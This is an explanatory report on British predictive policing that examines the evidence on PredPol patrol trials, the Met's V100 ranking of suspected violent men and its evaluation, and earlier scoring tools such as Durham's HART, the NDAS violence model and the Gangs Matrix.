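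The most favourable British result comes from Trafford, where police directed patrols using a near-repeat method called the "optimal forager", which likens burglars to foraging animals. According to Hutt and colleagues, Fielding and Jones estimated in 2012 that the scheme prevented 338 domestic burglaries over 12 months. The evaluators made a comparison but did not assign the patrols at random (a quasi-experimental design), so other changes in Trafford could account for some of the fall in burglaries. Hutt and colleagues do not say when or why the scheme ended.

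In London, an analysis of Hackney, Lewisham and Southwark found a slight fall in crime that was not statistically significant. Hutt and colleagues' later study of Southwark suggested that patrols of 10 to 20 minutes reduced crime in a box, while shorter or longer patrols had little effect. But only 108 crimes occurred in the boxes during the two months, and the researchers did not test whether the result was statistically significant, although they describe it that way in their abstract.

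They also found that boxes with no patrol had less crime than the same places a week earlier. One possible reason is regression to the mean. Software flags places after an unusually bad spell, and many would have become quieter anyway. Another is that officers skipped boxes they expected to be quiet. Either could make a useless patrol scheme look effective in a simple before-and-after comparison.

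openDemocracy listed the West Midlands and West Yorkshire forces among those that had reportedly tried PredPol, and both appear in a list of users and prospective users in Liberty's *Predictive policing*. Neither source gives results for them.

#### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence on whether PredPol's method reduces crime comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler and colleagues ran a field trial alongside the Kent test. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map from either the software or an analyst. The researchers chose the source at random, and the officers did not know which it was.

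Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that meant 7.4 per cent less crime than with no patrols in the boxes. They found no statistically significant effect from patrols in the analysts' boxes.

This does not establish that the software prevented more crime than the analysts. The estimated effects were 0.98 crimes per 1,000 minutes for the software and 0.47 for the analysts, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51, so the gap could easily be chance. Crime levels were almost the same on software days and analyst days. Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days each, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of a few per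 cent.

Another weakness of the 7.4 per cent estimate is that the researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they were free, and they were probably busier on days with more crime. This would make high patrol time coincide with low crime even if the patrols had no effect. Five of the paper's seven authors held shares in PredPol, and two of them had co-founded the company.

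### Why Kent stopped

Kent did not renew its contract when it ended in March 2018. The software cost £100,000 a year, and the force had reviewed its cost and effectiveness, according to KentOnline. The force said it was moving to a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses, and wanted tools that suited a wider range of crimes.

Superintendent John Phillips said that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show "that we have been able to reduce crime with that information". His statement fits the trial results. The force had good evidence for the forecasts, but much less about what happened after officers received them.

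Others still saw value in the software. The chairman of the Kent Police Federation, which represents officers, had found it "really useful" as a neighbourhood inspector, but said that rising crime and shrinking resources left officers less time to use it. PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause". In 2014 HMIC had praised the force for using PredPol to direct patrols to where they would have the greatest impact.

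Six months before Kent stopped, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, urged British forces to make predictive mapping a priority. RUSI's *Big Data and Policing* argued that the software was affordable, needed little training and would help forces do more with fewer officers. It cited a Kent review that found the software about ten times better at predicting crime than random patrols. But random patrols are a very low standard. In the 2013 test, even the analyst's boxes captured 33 times as much crime as random boxes would have in Sevenoaks, and 60 times as much in Maidstone.

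### Ordinary hotspot patrols

The evidence is stronger for hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a long record of crime. Hutt and colleagues report that a 2014 review of 19 evaluations, by Braga and colleagues, found that it significantly reduced crime overall without displacing it to nearby streets.

In one of the best-known experiments, researchers in Philadelphia ranked 120 hotspots by their crime over the previous three years, with more weight on recent years, and randomly chose half of them for foot patrols. The patrolled hotspots had 23 per cent less crime than the others. Officers were present 16 hours a day, five days a week, compared with an average of 31 minutes of patrol a day for each box in the Los Angeles trial.

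Shorter visits may also work. In Sacramento, police visited some of 42 hotspots for about 15 minutes every two hours over 90 days. Bryant and colleagues cite figures showing that serious crime fell by 25 per cent from the previous year in the hotspots with extra visits and rose by 27 per cent in those without. British police community support officers, who have fewer powers than constables, also reduced crime and disorder in a randomised trial of hotspot patrols.

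The Philadelphia researchers needed only a weighted count of past crimes to choose where to send officers. More complicated software is worth using only if it does better than such a count, and the Kent test did not show that it does. Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's method with maps of the previous three and seven days of crime. In the two Kent districts together, the seven-day map correctly predicted the locations of 58 crimes, compared with 65 for the analyst and 99 for the software. But a week of data is very little for boxes the size of a city block, most of which will have had no crime in that time. The software used a full year of data, and the researchers did not test it against a simple count over the same year.

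The Los Angeles results suggest that a simple count might have done nearly as well. In Southwest division, 97 per cent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62 per cent after 30 days, so much of the forecast must have come from each place's long-term record, which a count also captures. But Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat standard hotspot maps, so the extra mathematics may improve accuracy somewhat. Bryant and colleagues warned that such a gain might not justify the price of the software and the work of policing its predictions.

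Automation can also save time. Kent's analyst spent hours each day placing boxes, and The Independent reported that PredPol freed the force's analysts to concentrate on individual offenders. But a computer can also map last year's crimes automatically, so the time saved supports automated mapping in general.

These trials are old, and newer software may perform better, particularly with more accurate crime locations. A study of predictive analytics listed by the College of Policing relies on documents and interviews, so it will not measure the effect on crime. The pilots of the national map could measure it if randomly chosen areas used a plain map of the past year's crime and the others used the predictive map, with radio data to show where officers went.

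## How do police rank the most dangerous men?

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) ranks men suspected of violence against women and girls by adding up the seriousness of the offences reported against them over the past year. The 100 men with the highest totals are eligible for the V100, and detectives then look for ways to arrest or restrain them. The ranking uses no AI, and a man can appear on it without a conviction.

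The fullest account of the method is the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023). In such an assessment, an organisation sets out the privacy risks of processing personal data and how it will limit them. The programme began in June 2023, and the Met signed the sixth version of the assessment in September 2025.

### The score

To enter the ranking, a person must be over 18 and have been named as a suspect in at least two separate reports from the past 365 days, for offences on different dates against female victims over ten. Women made up around 10 per cent of the suspects in early tests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *VAWG 100* (2024), an assessment of the programme's effects on equality. The Met leaves women off the operational list because the programme targets male violence.

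Officers cannot add a man to the ranking based on intelligence reports or their own opinion of him, but they can remove one. In about 80 per cent of crime reports, the suspect's name came from victims or witnesses. For the other reports, the Met's records do not show whether the victim named the suspect directly to an officer.

Software then gives each alleged offence a value from the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights offences by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines set as the starting sentence. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains how the index's designers scored about 700 offences. The starting sentence for homicide is 15 years, or 5,475 days. Where the starting sentence is a fine, they counted the days a person would have to work at the minimum wage to pay it, which gave one, two or three points.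 Where it is a community sentence, they based the score on the hours of unpaid work.

The designers used starting points because the sentences courts impose depend partly on the offender's record. Two identical assaults should have the same harm score even if one attacker has ten previous convictions.

A suspect's score is the sum of the values for every relevant offence alleged against him in the past 365 days. The three invented suspects below show how this works. The value for rape, 1,825 days (five years), comes from the original 2016 index.

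| Suspect | Reports in the past 365 days | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two rapes on different dates | 2 × 1,825 | 3,650 |
| B | Thirty minor offences, each starting at a fine worth three points | 30 × 3 | 90 |
| C | One homicide | 1 × 5,475 | Not ranked |

B has fifteen times as many reports as A but about a fortieth of the score. C is accused of the most serious offence but is not ranked because he has only one report. A second report, for a three-point offence against another woman, would give him a score of 5,478 and place him above A. Once the first of the two reports against A is more than a year old, only one will count and he will drop out of the ranking, even if nothing about him has changed.

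Real scores vary even more than these. The original ranking had about 35,000 suspects, and half scored 11 days or less. Some men at the top scored more than 10,000 days, the equivalent of six alleged rapes in a year. In an early analysis, murder or rape was the most serious allegation against 92 per cent of the men on the V100.

The Metropolitan Police concluded that the top 100 are "thousands of times more dangerous" than the vast majority of suspects. A score of 10,000 is about 900 times a score of 11, so the claim is exaggerated for a typical suspect. It also assumes that the allegations are true and that danger rises in proportion to prison time. B's victims might reasonably dispute the second assumption, since repeated harassment can do far more damage than the total fines suggest.

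A different severity index could produce a different list. Ashby compared the Cambridge index with the Office for National Statistics' severity score and found that they gave substantially different results when used to choose which crime types and areas to prioritise. He did not test them on suspects, but the V100 has the same weakness, because a man's rank depends heavily on how many minor offences the index treats as equal to one serious offence.

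#### Is the V100 a prediction?

The score measures only past allegations, but the Metropolitan Police uses it to judge who is dangerous now. The Met's equality assessment described the men it was looking for as those "most likely to commit serious violent and sex crimes". The V100 is therefore a form of person-based prediction, even though no software estimates how likely a man is to offend again.

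The list's precision is unknown. The Metropolitan Police wrote that most V100 suspects had a "high probability" of causing further harm, and that it would soon calculate the figure using past records of suspects and convictions. The version of the equality assessment signed in September 2025 still describes this calculation as future work. The assessment also mentions a separate project to predict offending with algorithms, and presents the V100 as a way to take some action in the meantime.

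The V100 ranks named suspects, so it would miss a serial attacker whose victims did not know who he was, unless police had already identified him in at least two of the cases. Yet the Met justifies the list partly by the case of John Worboys, a London taxi driver who raped passengers over several years before his conviction.

### From the ranking to an arrest

Analysts produce the ranking each month and pass on only the top 100 names. Two teams check why each new man is on the list, because a duplicate record or an error in the crime database can inflate a score. Local intelligence officers then write a profile of him. At a preliminary meeting, a senior detective can remove anyone later evidence has cleared. During rehearsals, officers found that one man was on the list because of a murder, although police had since charged somebody else with it.

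The remaining names go to a tasking meeting, where specialists suggest tactics and the Metropolitan Police assigns each man to a local investigator. The Met takes on about 15 new men at each meeting, though the number varies from nine to 29. It opens cases faster than it closes them, so it usually has more than 100 open at once. By 20 October 2025 it had assigned 450 people, according to its *Freedom of information request reference no*, a reply in which it refused to disclose its tactics.

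The data protection assessment gives some idea of what the Met does with the names of the men it ranks as most dangerous. The Met sends the names to Europol, the European Union's police agency, to see whether other countries hold intelligence on the men. It compares their custody photographs with images from other investigations. It also compares number-plate camera records of their vehicles' movements with the locations of unsolved sexual offences. It uses a note on the Police National Computer to ask any officer who meets one of the men to file a report about the encounter.

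The Metropolitan Police argues that the V100 causes "no increases in intrusion", because police already have a duty to investigate every serious allegation. That is hard to reconcile with how police treat men once they are on the list. They look for links between these men and crimes that nobody has accused them of, which they do not routinely do for men ranked outside the top 100.

#### "Achilles heel" arrests

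Violence against women is often hard to prove, so officers may first pursue a man for an offence that is easier to prove, such as theft, drug offences or carrying a weapon. The Met calls this an "Achilles heel" approach. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that men who abuse women often commit other serious crimes, including drug dealing, extortion and robbery, and that earlier victims often feel safe enough to give evidence once the man is in custody (Jacques, 2025, *Commissioner welcomes government announcement on V100 style tactics*).

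Officers still need proper grounds to arrest him for the theft, but they use unproven allegations to decide whose thefts to pursue this hard. A man the Met has ranked wrongly could therefore go to prison for a minor offence that police would otherwise have ignored, even if he is never charged with violence.

By March 2025 police had charged 126 people from the list with 574 offences, including rape, grievous bodily harm and attempted murder, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing. The programme reached its 200th conviction in April 2026, the Metropolitan Police reported in *Met cuts harm against women by London’s most dangerous men*. The sentences totalled more than 676 years, and officers also obtained 157 court orders to restrict the men's behaviour.

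That is an average of about 3.4 years per conviction, less than the five-year value the index gives to a single rape, so many of the convictions were probably for lesser offences. The Met did not publish a breakdown. A conviction for robbery does not show that an allegation of rape was true, so the number of convictions is weak evidence of how accurate the ranking is.

#### Leaving the list

The Met closes a case if the man dies, is deported, leaves London permanently, or receives a prison sentence or hospital order of at least four years. If he receives between six months and four years, the case becomes dormant, meaning officers pause their work and can restart it later.

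A case also becomes dormant if the man has no open investigations and no convictions connected with the programme since he joined the list. This would usually include a man whom officers investigated without finding enough evidence to charge him. If a court finds a man not guilty of an offence, the Met removes it from his score, and if he then falls below the threshold, it reviews whether to stop work on him. The Met keeps a permanent record of everyone it has assigned for investigation.

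### What the suspect is told

The Met does not tell a man that he is on the V100, because a warning could make it harder to gather evidence against him. Its general privacy notice explains how to request personal data, but a senior officer in covert policing reviews any request about the V100 and takes legal advice on the reply. He also has a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but this right is of little use to a man who does not know the police have ranked him.

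The Metropolitan Police promises to share the names only with people who need them for a particular case, unlike "previous lists", which may refer to the Gangs Matrix, its former database of suspected gang members. But the force also describes sending the whole monthly list to Europol. It was more careful with the note on the Police National Computer, which it worded so that it did not reveal that the man was a suspect. It had discovered that at least one local council had access to the system, and was concerned that a council might refuse him housing.

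In its assessment, the Met rates the likelihood that an innocent person will reach the top 100 as low and the impact as moderate to high. It gives no figure to support the likelihood rating. One mitigation it lists is that the programme protects victims, which may justify the risk to an innocent person but doesn't reduce it. The Met also rates it as highly likely that some demographic groups will be disproportionately represented.

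The Met's data protection officer considered wrongly including someone the biggest data protection risk, and gave the example of malicious accusations during a bitter divorce. Requiring two reports offers limited protection against this, because the same person can make both. A single false rape allegation also adds as much to a man's score as about 600 three-point offences.

The argument for using allegations is still strong. About 65 per cent of the offences the Met analysed involved domestic violence, where victims are especially likely to withdraw from a case. A list restricted to convicted men would leave out many who had attacked several women and frightened them into silence. If police instead investigated each report as it came in, a detective with one weak case might not realise that colleagues elsewhere in London had three more against the same man.

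Reopening an old case can also put the victim at risk, because the suspect may threaten her to stop her from cooperating. The Met rates both the likelihood and the impact of this as "unknown" and says that nobody has researched it. In September 2025 the data protection officer recommended an evaluation of whether any of the risks had materialised, to be done before the force shared V100 data with outside partners.

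### The June 2026 evaluation

In June 2026 the Met announced the results of an evaluation by a University of Pennsylvania professor, who had studied almost two years of offending by over 25,000 people. According to the force, the men it targeted committed 54 per cent less harmful offending and 53 per cent less violent offending than predicted. After six months the figures were 50 and 44 per cent respectively.

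The Met did not name the professor or explain how the study calculated the predicted offending. Police Professional's *Met's V100 cuts VAWG harm by half, study finds* (2026) called the research independent but added nothing about the method. The size of the reduction depends on the prediction, so the results are difficult to assess without knowing how it was calculated.

#### Regression to the mean

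Regression to the mean, which complicated the Southwark patrol results, is a risk here too, because the programme selects men after an exceptionally bad year. Suppose 1,000 men each have a 10 per cent chance of facing a rape allegation in any given year. In the first year about 100 do, and they go to the top of the ranking. In the second year only about ten of those 100 face another allegation, so the group's recorded harm falls by about 90 per cent without any police action.

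If the professor predicted each man's offending from his own record before he joined the list, this effect could account for much or all of the 54 per cent. It would be much better to compare the men with similar men whom the police did not target. The study seems to have done something like this, since its data covered more than 25,000 offenders and the Met had targeted only a few hundred. But the targeted men had the highest scores, so few untargeted men may have resembled them.

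A stronger test would compare men who narrowly made the top 100 with men who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be almost the same apart from the extra police attention. If the men on the list then offended much less, the programme would be the most likely reason.

#### Time in prison

A man who spends half the year in prison has half as much time to attack women outside. If V100 officers put him there, the resulting fall in offending is a benefit of the programme. But many of these men are suspects in murders and rapes, and some would have gone to prison anyway. The Metropolitan Police noted in its equality assessment that the 100 names would include men already in prison. A fair prediction would have to allow for this, but the Met did not report whether the study did.

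The Met also gave no margin of error. If the study used the Cambridge index, the total for a few hundred men would depend mainly on a small number of rape and murder allegations, and a few more or fewer could change the percentage substantially. The percentage could also understate the programme's effect if V100 investigations encourage more victims to come forward, because their reports would raise recorded harm.

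In the announcement, the Metropolitan Police described the men identified by the programme each month as the most harmful 10 per cent of offenders, who cause more harm than the other 90 per cent combined. The 10 per cent figure cannot be right as written, because the force also reported that analysts screen almost 60,000 people a month, up from the original 35,000, and 100 men are less than 0.2 per cent of 60,000. The top 10 per cent may well cause most of the harm, but that group would contain about 6,000 people, most of whom the V100 never reaches.

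Rowley also claimed in December 2025 that the programme had doubled the likelihood of arrest for the most dangerous offenders. That is plausible, since the programme's purpose is to arrest them, but it measures what the police did, not how much violence they prevented. The published evidence makes it likely that the V100 has put some violent men in prison sooner, but it does not justify the claim that the programme halved the harm they caused.

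### Do the lists find the right men?

Part of the case for ranking suspects is that forces did badly without it. In 2021 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, asked forces to identify the individuals who posed the highest risk to women and girls in their area. The forces named 40 but had not previously recognised or managed 34 of them as their most prolific repeat offenders. More than half of the 40 had been offending against women and girls for over five years without an effective police strategy to deal with them, according to the College of Policing's *High harm high frequency domestic abuse perpetrators*.

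The forces could evidently find these people when somebody asked, but they had no routine for bringing the names to a senior officer's attention, which even a crude monthly ranking provides.

Many forces have ranked lists of perpetrators, but some researchers think the rankings are poor. In *Police struggle to identify the riskiest domestic abuse perpetrators*, Godfrey and Gadd criticised a common method called RFGV, which scores suspects on the recency, frequency and gravity of incidents and the vulnerability of the victim. They found men with very similar histories near the top, middle and bottom of perpetrator lists, which often contain hundreds or thousands of names.

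They described two men from one force's list. The first was involved in 340 incidents over 20 years, including an indecent assault on a teenage girl, arson and harassment of his former partner. The second was involved in 396 incidents over 25 years. Police twice found missing girls in his home, and he had kicked his pregnant partner in the stomach. The method ranked the first man more than a thousand places above the second.

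This is good evidence that the ranking does not reflect a man's whole history, but weaker evidence that it fails to show who is dangerous now. The second man was in prison when Godfrey and Gadd wrote, which is a sensible reason to rank him lower. A gap of a thousand places in a long list may also reflect only a small difference in score if most of the scores are close together. To show that one ranking is better than another, researchers would have to check which men went on to commit serious violence.

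Godfrey and Gadd proposed a "life-course" approach, which examines how a man's offending has developed and whether it is becoming more frequent or more serious. Part of their criticism also applies to the V100, although it uses a different score from the one they criticised. The V100 covers only the past 365 days and does not account for whether the offences are escalating. A man who has attacked every partner he has ever had may have no recent reports against him when he leaves prison after three years, and so would not appear in the ranking.

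### V1000

London has about 15 per cent of the population of England and Wales, so a national list in proportion to the V100 would have fewer than 700 names. If the risk were the same everywhere, Marsh's proposed V1000 would go slightly further down the ranking than the V100 does.

McCaffrey reported that the V1000 would use AI. The V100 does not, so the proposal could mean two things. Police could apply the Met's arithmetic to every force's crime reports, which would need no AI but would require them to match records of the same man across forces. Or they could build a new model that predicts offending, in which case any success of the V100 would be poor evidence that the V1000 would work.

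The government's requests to forces have been less specific. The Home Office's *Top perpetrators of VAWG targeted under new national strategy* (September 2024) announced a national approach to "data-driven tools" for finding the most dangerous perpetrators of violence against women and girls. The tools would combine different kinds of police data and help build risk profiles of both perpetrators and victims. A taskforce at the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the work of chief constables, was to write a framework for forces. The Home Office wanted to "standardise the use of predictive technologies" but did not propose a single national list.

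In December 2025 the government said it would encourage all forces to copy the tactics the Met uses in the V100, as Jacques reported. A force could do that with its own list and scoring method.

There is no public evidence that a V1000 was operating by summer 2026. In October 2025, when a member of the public asked about plans to extend the V100, the Metropolitan Police said the V100 was its own initiative and referred questions about other forces to those forces. But interest in the idea is unlikely to fade. The *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment*, from the national police centre for violence against women and public protection (NCVPP), listed repeat perpetrators among five critical threats.

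### The Cheshire and Merseyside project

A research project that appeared on the College of Policing's website in July 2026 is the closest thing to an AI version of the V1000. Godfrey helps lead it at the University of Liverpool, working with Cheshire Police, Merseyside Police and the computer company Dell. The researchers will use software to analyse officers' notes about incidents, something the College says nobody has attempted on this scale.

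| | V100 | Cheshire and Merseyside project |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Crime reports naming the suspect | Officers' notes and existing risk scores |
| Period covered | Past 365 days | Several years |
| Weights | Fixed by sentencing guidelines | Learned from past cases |
| Result | Sum of alleged harm | Prediction of future offending |
| Status | In use since June 2023 | Research |

The researchers will train several models on a few years of data, then test them on separate historical records to see how well they predict what the men did next. Some will be older machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines, which learn a boundary between high-risk and low-risk cases. Others will be language models, including BERT and Llama, which can take account of the wording and context of a note. The researchers plan to run the models on local computers to keep the data secure, and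 to measure how often the models wrongly flag a man as dangerous and how often they miss one who is.

Officers' notes may contain warnings that a list of offences leaves out. A crime report might list only criminal damage, while the officer wrote in the notes that the man broke his partner's phone as she tried to call for help. A model trained on many such cases could learn to treat that detail as a sign of danger. The V100 would give the offence the same score with or without it.

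But notes also reflect officers' opinions of the people involved. If officers tend to write doubtfully about women who have been drinking, a model could learn to rank the men who attack those women lower. The researchers plan to look for such language, which they call "credibility signalling". They will also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. If they use later police records, a man whose victims never call the police again will appear not to have reoffended.

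The researchers should compare the models with the V100's score as well as the forces' existing approach, because the score needs only crime reports and a published table of values. An officer can explain the score to a court in a few minutes, but explaining a language model trained on thousands of notes would be much harder.

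## What happened to earlier British tools that scored individuals?

British police forces and government researchers were scoring people with software long before the Cheshire and Merseyside project. Four earlier tools show how such projects have tended to end. Durham Constabulary stopped using its tool because it took too much work to maintain, and a national model for predicting gun and knife violence failed in testing. The Metropolitan Police closed its database of alleged gang members after admitting that the database had been run unlawfully. A Ministry of Justice model never left the research stage.

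| Tool | Who received a score | What the score estimated | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm Assessment Risk Tool | People under arrest in Durham | Serious offence, lesser offence or none within two years | In use from 2016; dropped in 2020 |
| "Most serious violence" model | People known to four police forces | First serious violence with a gun or knife within two years | Ethics committee advised rejection in July 2020 |
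| Gangs Matrix | Alleged gang members and possible victims in London | Risk of gang violence, as a traffic-light colour | Met announced closure in February 2024 |
| Ministry of Justice models | People known to the Probation Service | Conviction for serious violence within nine years | Research only |

### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

After an arrest, a custody officer decides whether to charge the suspect, grant bail, drop the case or deal with it out of court. Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to inform that decision. It rated suspects high risk if it forecast that they would commit a serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence. It rated them moderate risk if it forecast only lesser offences, and low risk if it forecast none. Urwin tested the tool in *Algorithmic Forecasting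 of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), while she was the force's head of criminal justice.

HART was a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether a suspect is under 21 and how many earlier offences are on record, and ends in a forecast. The developers built 509 trees using data on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Each tree used a random selection of those events and of 34 predictors, including age, sex, past offending, postcode and the number of intelligence reports about the suspect. Each tree's forecast counted as one vote, and HART placed the suspect in the risk group with the most votes. In one very close vote, a suspect was placed in the low-risk group with 198 votes, against 196 for moderate and 115 for high.

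The method also let the developers choose which mistakes to avoid. Geoffrey Barnes, who built the model, regarded this as the real power of machine learning, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Durham most wanted to avoid rating someone low risk who then committed a serious offence, so it accepted more false alarms. Urwin tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it.

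| Forecast | Share of all forecasts | Serious offence within two years | Lesser offences only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 51% | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 31% | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

HART's forecasts were right 62.8 per cent of the time, down from 68.5 per cent when the developers tested it on the data they had used to build it. Rating every suspect moderate risk would have been right 48 per cent of the time. Of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence, HART had rated 53 per cent high risk and most of the rest moderate risk.

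The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* gave much higher accuracy figures: 98 per cent for low-risk forecasts and 88 per cent for high-risk ones. Both match Urwin's results, but only under looser definitions than HART's own, which gave 79 and 34 per cent. The 98 per cent figure counts a low-risk forecast as right if the suspect committed no serious offence, even if he committed several lesser ones. The 88 per cent figure counts a high-risk forecast as right if the suspect committed any offence, even a minor theft.

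The "serious offences" in these results also included unproven ones. Urwin looked closely at three of the 108 suspects whom HART had rated low risk and who then counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third, the suspect who had missed the moderate group by two votes. HART therefore partly predicted whom Durham's officers would arrest.

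That is why its use of postcodes was contentious. If police patrol one estate heavily, they will probably arrest more of the people who live there, and a model trained on those arrests will give someone with an address on the estate a higher risk score than someone who behaves the same way in a quiet village. Urwin acknowledged this problem, but argued that a model has to reflect real patterns to be accurate, and that removing a useful predictor could leave victims without protection. A force can test this on its own model by removing the postcode and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If the loss is small, keeping the postcode is hard to justify.

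The count of intelligence reports has a similar weakness, because HART took no account of whether the reports were true. High-risk suspects averaged 71 reports each and low-risk suspects fewer than two. Wilding and Burgess noted that Durham was also criticised for using sociodemographic data. A short case summary by Best Practice AI, a much weaker source than Urwin's thesis, describes profiles from the data company Experian that covered family composition, occupation and names linked to ethnicity.

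Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, although *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) gives 2021 as the last year of use. The force said it took too many resources to keep refreshing the model and to meet the proper legal and ethical standards (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). The model did need refreshing, as its accuracy among people in custody in 2016–17 was only 53.8 per cent, nine points lower than in the 2013 test.

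### The "most serious violence" model

The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office-funded project that West Midlands Police led for several forces, tried to predict a much rarer event. Its model was meant to identify people who would commit their first act of "most serious violence" with a gun or knife within two years.

The police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees the force, publishes the papers of an ethics committee that advises on such projects. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) sets out how the model worked. The NDAS team collected crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and data on organised crime groups from four forces, and calculated three kinds of indicator for each person:

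- their history in police records, including how often they had been a victim
- how closely the text of reports about them resembled language about guns and knives, on a scale from zero to one
- how closely their contacts linked them to people charged with serious violence

The model combined these into a risk score for everyone known to the police. The team left out race and location, but a person's score could still depend on whom they knew or on crimes against them. NDAS argued that the effect on privacy was minimal because the police already held the data. This overlooks the judgement the model added about each person's future.

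In late 2019 NDAS described the model as nearly ready for use. Its staff believed that of the 100 people with the highest risk, 54 in the West Midlands or 74 in West Yorkshire would commit such an offence. They then found a coding flaw that invalidated those figures. The National Data Analytics Solution's *Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) described the true precision as "significantly lower" but did not explain the error. One common mistake with this effect is to train a model on information from after the forecast date, so that it appears to predict events that are already in its data.

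According to the submission, the team tried five versions of the target. Precision was highest for the broadest, which covered any serious violence, with or without a weapon, by anyone, including people who had done it before. Even that was below the precision NDAS had previously claimed. The original target was harder to predict, so its true precision must have been lower still. Picking names at random from the roughly 400,000 people on record would have found a future serious offender 1.9 per cent of the time.

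NDAS then proposed using the broader version to refine lists that police had already drawn up. It tested the idea on historical data from Project Guardian, a West Midlands scheme to prevent knife crime. Guardian's method selected 65 people, of whom 24 (37 per cent) went on to commit serious violence within two years. The NDAS model rated 29 of the 65 as an elevated risk, and 13 of those (45 per cent) did so.

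NDAS called these results preliminary, and the sample is too small to show an improvement. The model would have left out 36 of Guardian's 65 people, and 11 of those 36 went on to commit serious violence, compared with 13 of the 29 it would have kept. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The ethics committee had been uneasy since the spring, when it learned of the flaw. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), one member called the flaw "a stark reminder" that police might have acted against people without a reasonable basis. Another asked whether police data lacked the information needed to predict violence. NDAS replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based only on the model.

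On 1 July 2020 the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project, as West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) records. NDAS had not explained how the model would improve on existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or what police would do to the young people it flagged. The committee had raised these concerns more than once, and one member felt NDAS was pushing the project forward "no matter what".

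At the same meeting, the committee supported a different NDAS model, for finding cases of modern slavery, subject to minor changes. NDAS returned the following year with another violent crime project. West Midlands PCC's *Advice relating to Ethics Committee Briefing Notes* (2021) contains the legal advice on that project. By 2025 West Midlands Police was testing a score for the harm of a person's current offending and a model of who might progress from minor to serious crime, though Setchi and colleagues reported that the force was not yet using either in operations.

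### The Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police ran its Gangs Violence Matrix from 2012, so it had far more time to correct the tool's faults. The force created it after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming its victims, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Each person had a traffic-light risk rating based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including their social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

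The Met's Gangs Matrix put possible attackers and possible victims on one list, which was a basic mistake. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, investigated in 2018 and found that the Met had failed to distinguish between them and had shared too much data with outside organisations, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*. An organisation that received a victim's name could therefore have taken him for a gang member. Mixing the two groups also makes the ratings hard to test. If police list a teenager as a risk and somebody stabs him a year later, the entry was right only if it meant that he was a possible victim.

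The ICO served the Met with an enforcement notice in November 2018. It found that the force had gone several years without effective central oversight or auditing of the data, and had no equality impact assessment to show that it had considered discrimination. The ICO was concerned about damage and distress to the "disproportionate number of young, black men on the Matrix", according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. The Met removed 374 people from the database to comply, but maintained that it had "saved lives".

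In February 2022 Liberty began a legal challenge to the Gangs Violence Matrix on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. The Met settled that November, shortly before the hearing. It admitted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). In *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), the Met still called such tools "essential in protecting the public".

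Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that by then the force had removed more than 1,100 people, almost two thirds of those on the database, leaving roughly 600. Since the Met could remove so many people from a list it considered essential, it probably had little reason to keep most of them on it.

The Met also agreed that, if people asked, it would tell them whether they were on the Matrix and who had received their data. It launched the V100 seven months later without a similar promise. In February 2024 it announced that it would stop using the Matrix altogether. The claimants and their lawyers warned that the Matrix's replacement would repeat the racial discrimination (Liberty, *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn*, 2024).

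### The Ministry of Justice's "murder prediction" research

In April 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the UK was creating a tool "to identify people most likely to kill". The Ministry of Justice replied that this was a research project, not an operational tool. The study that Setchi and colleagues did for the ministry supports that description, although they also recommended using some of the findings in practice.

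The project began in 2021, when the prime minister asked whether sharing more police data could help the Probation Service judge which people under its supervision might commit serious violence. Probation officers already use statistical risk scores, including one for serious non-sexual violence, alongside their own judgement. The ministry wanted to know whether new data or newer methods would improve on that score.

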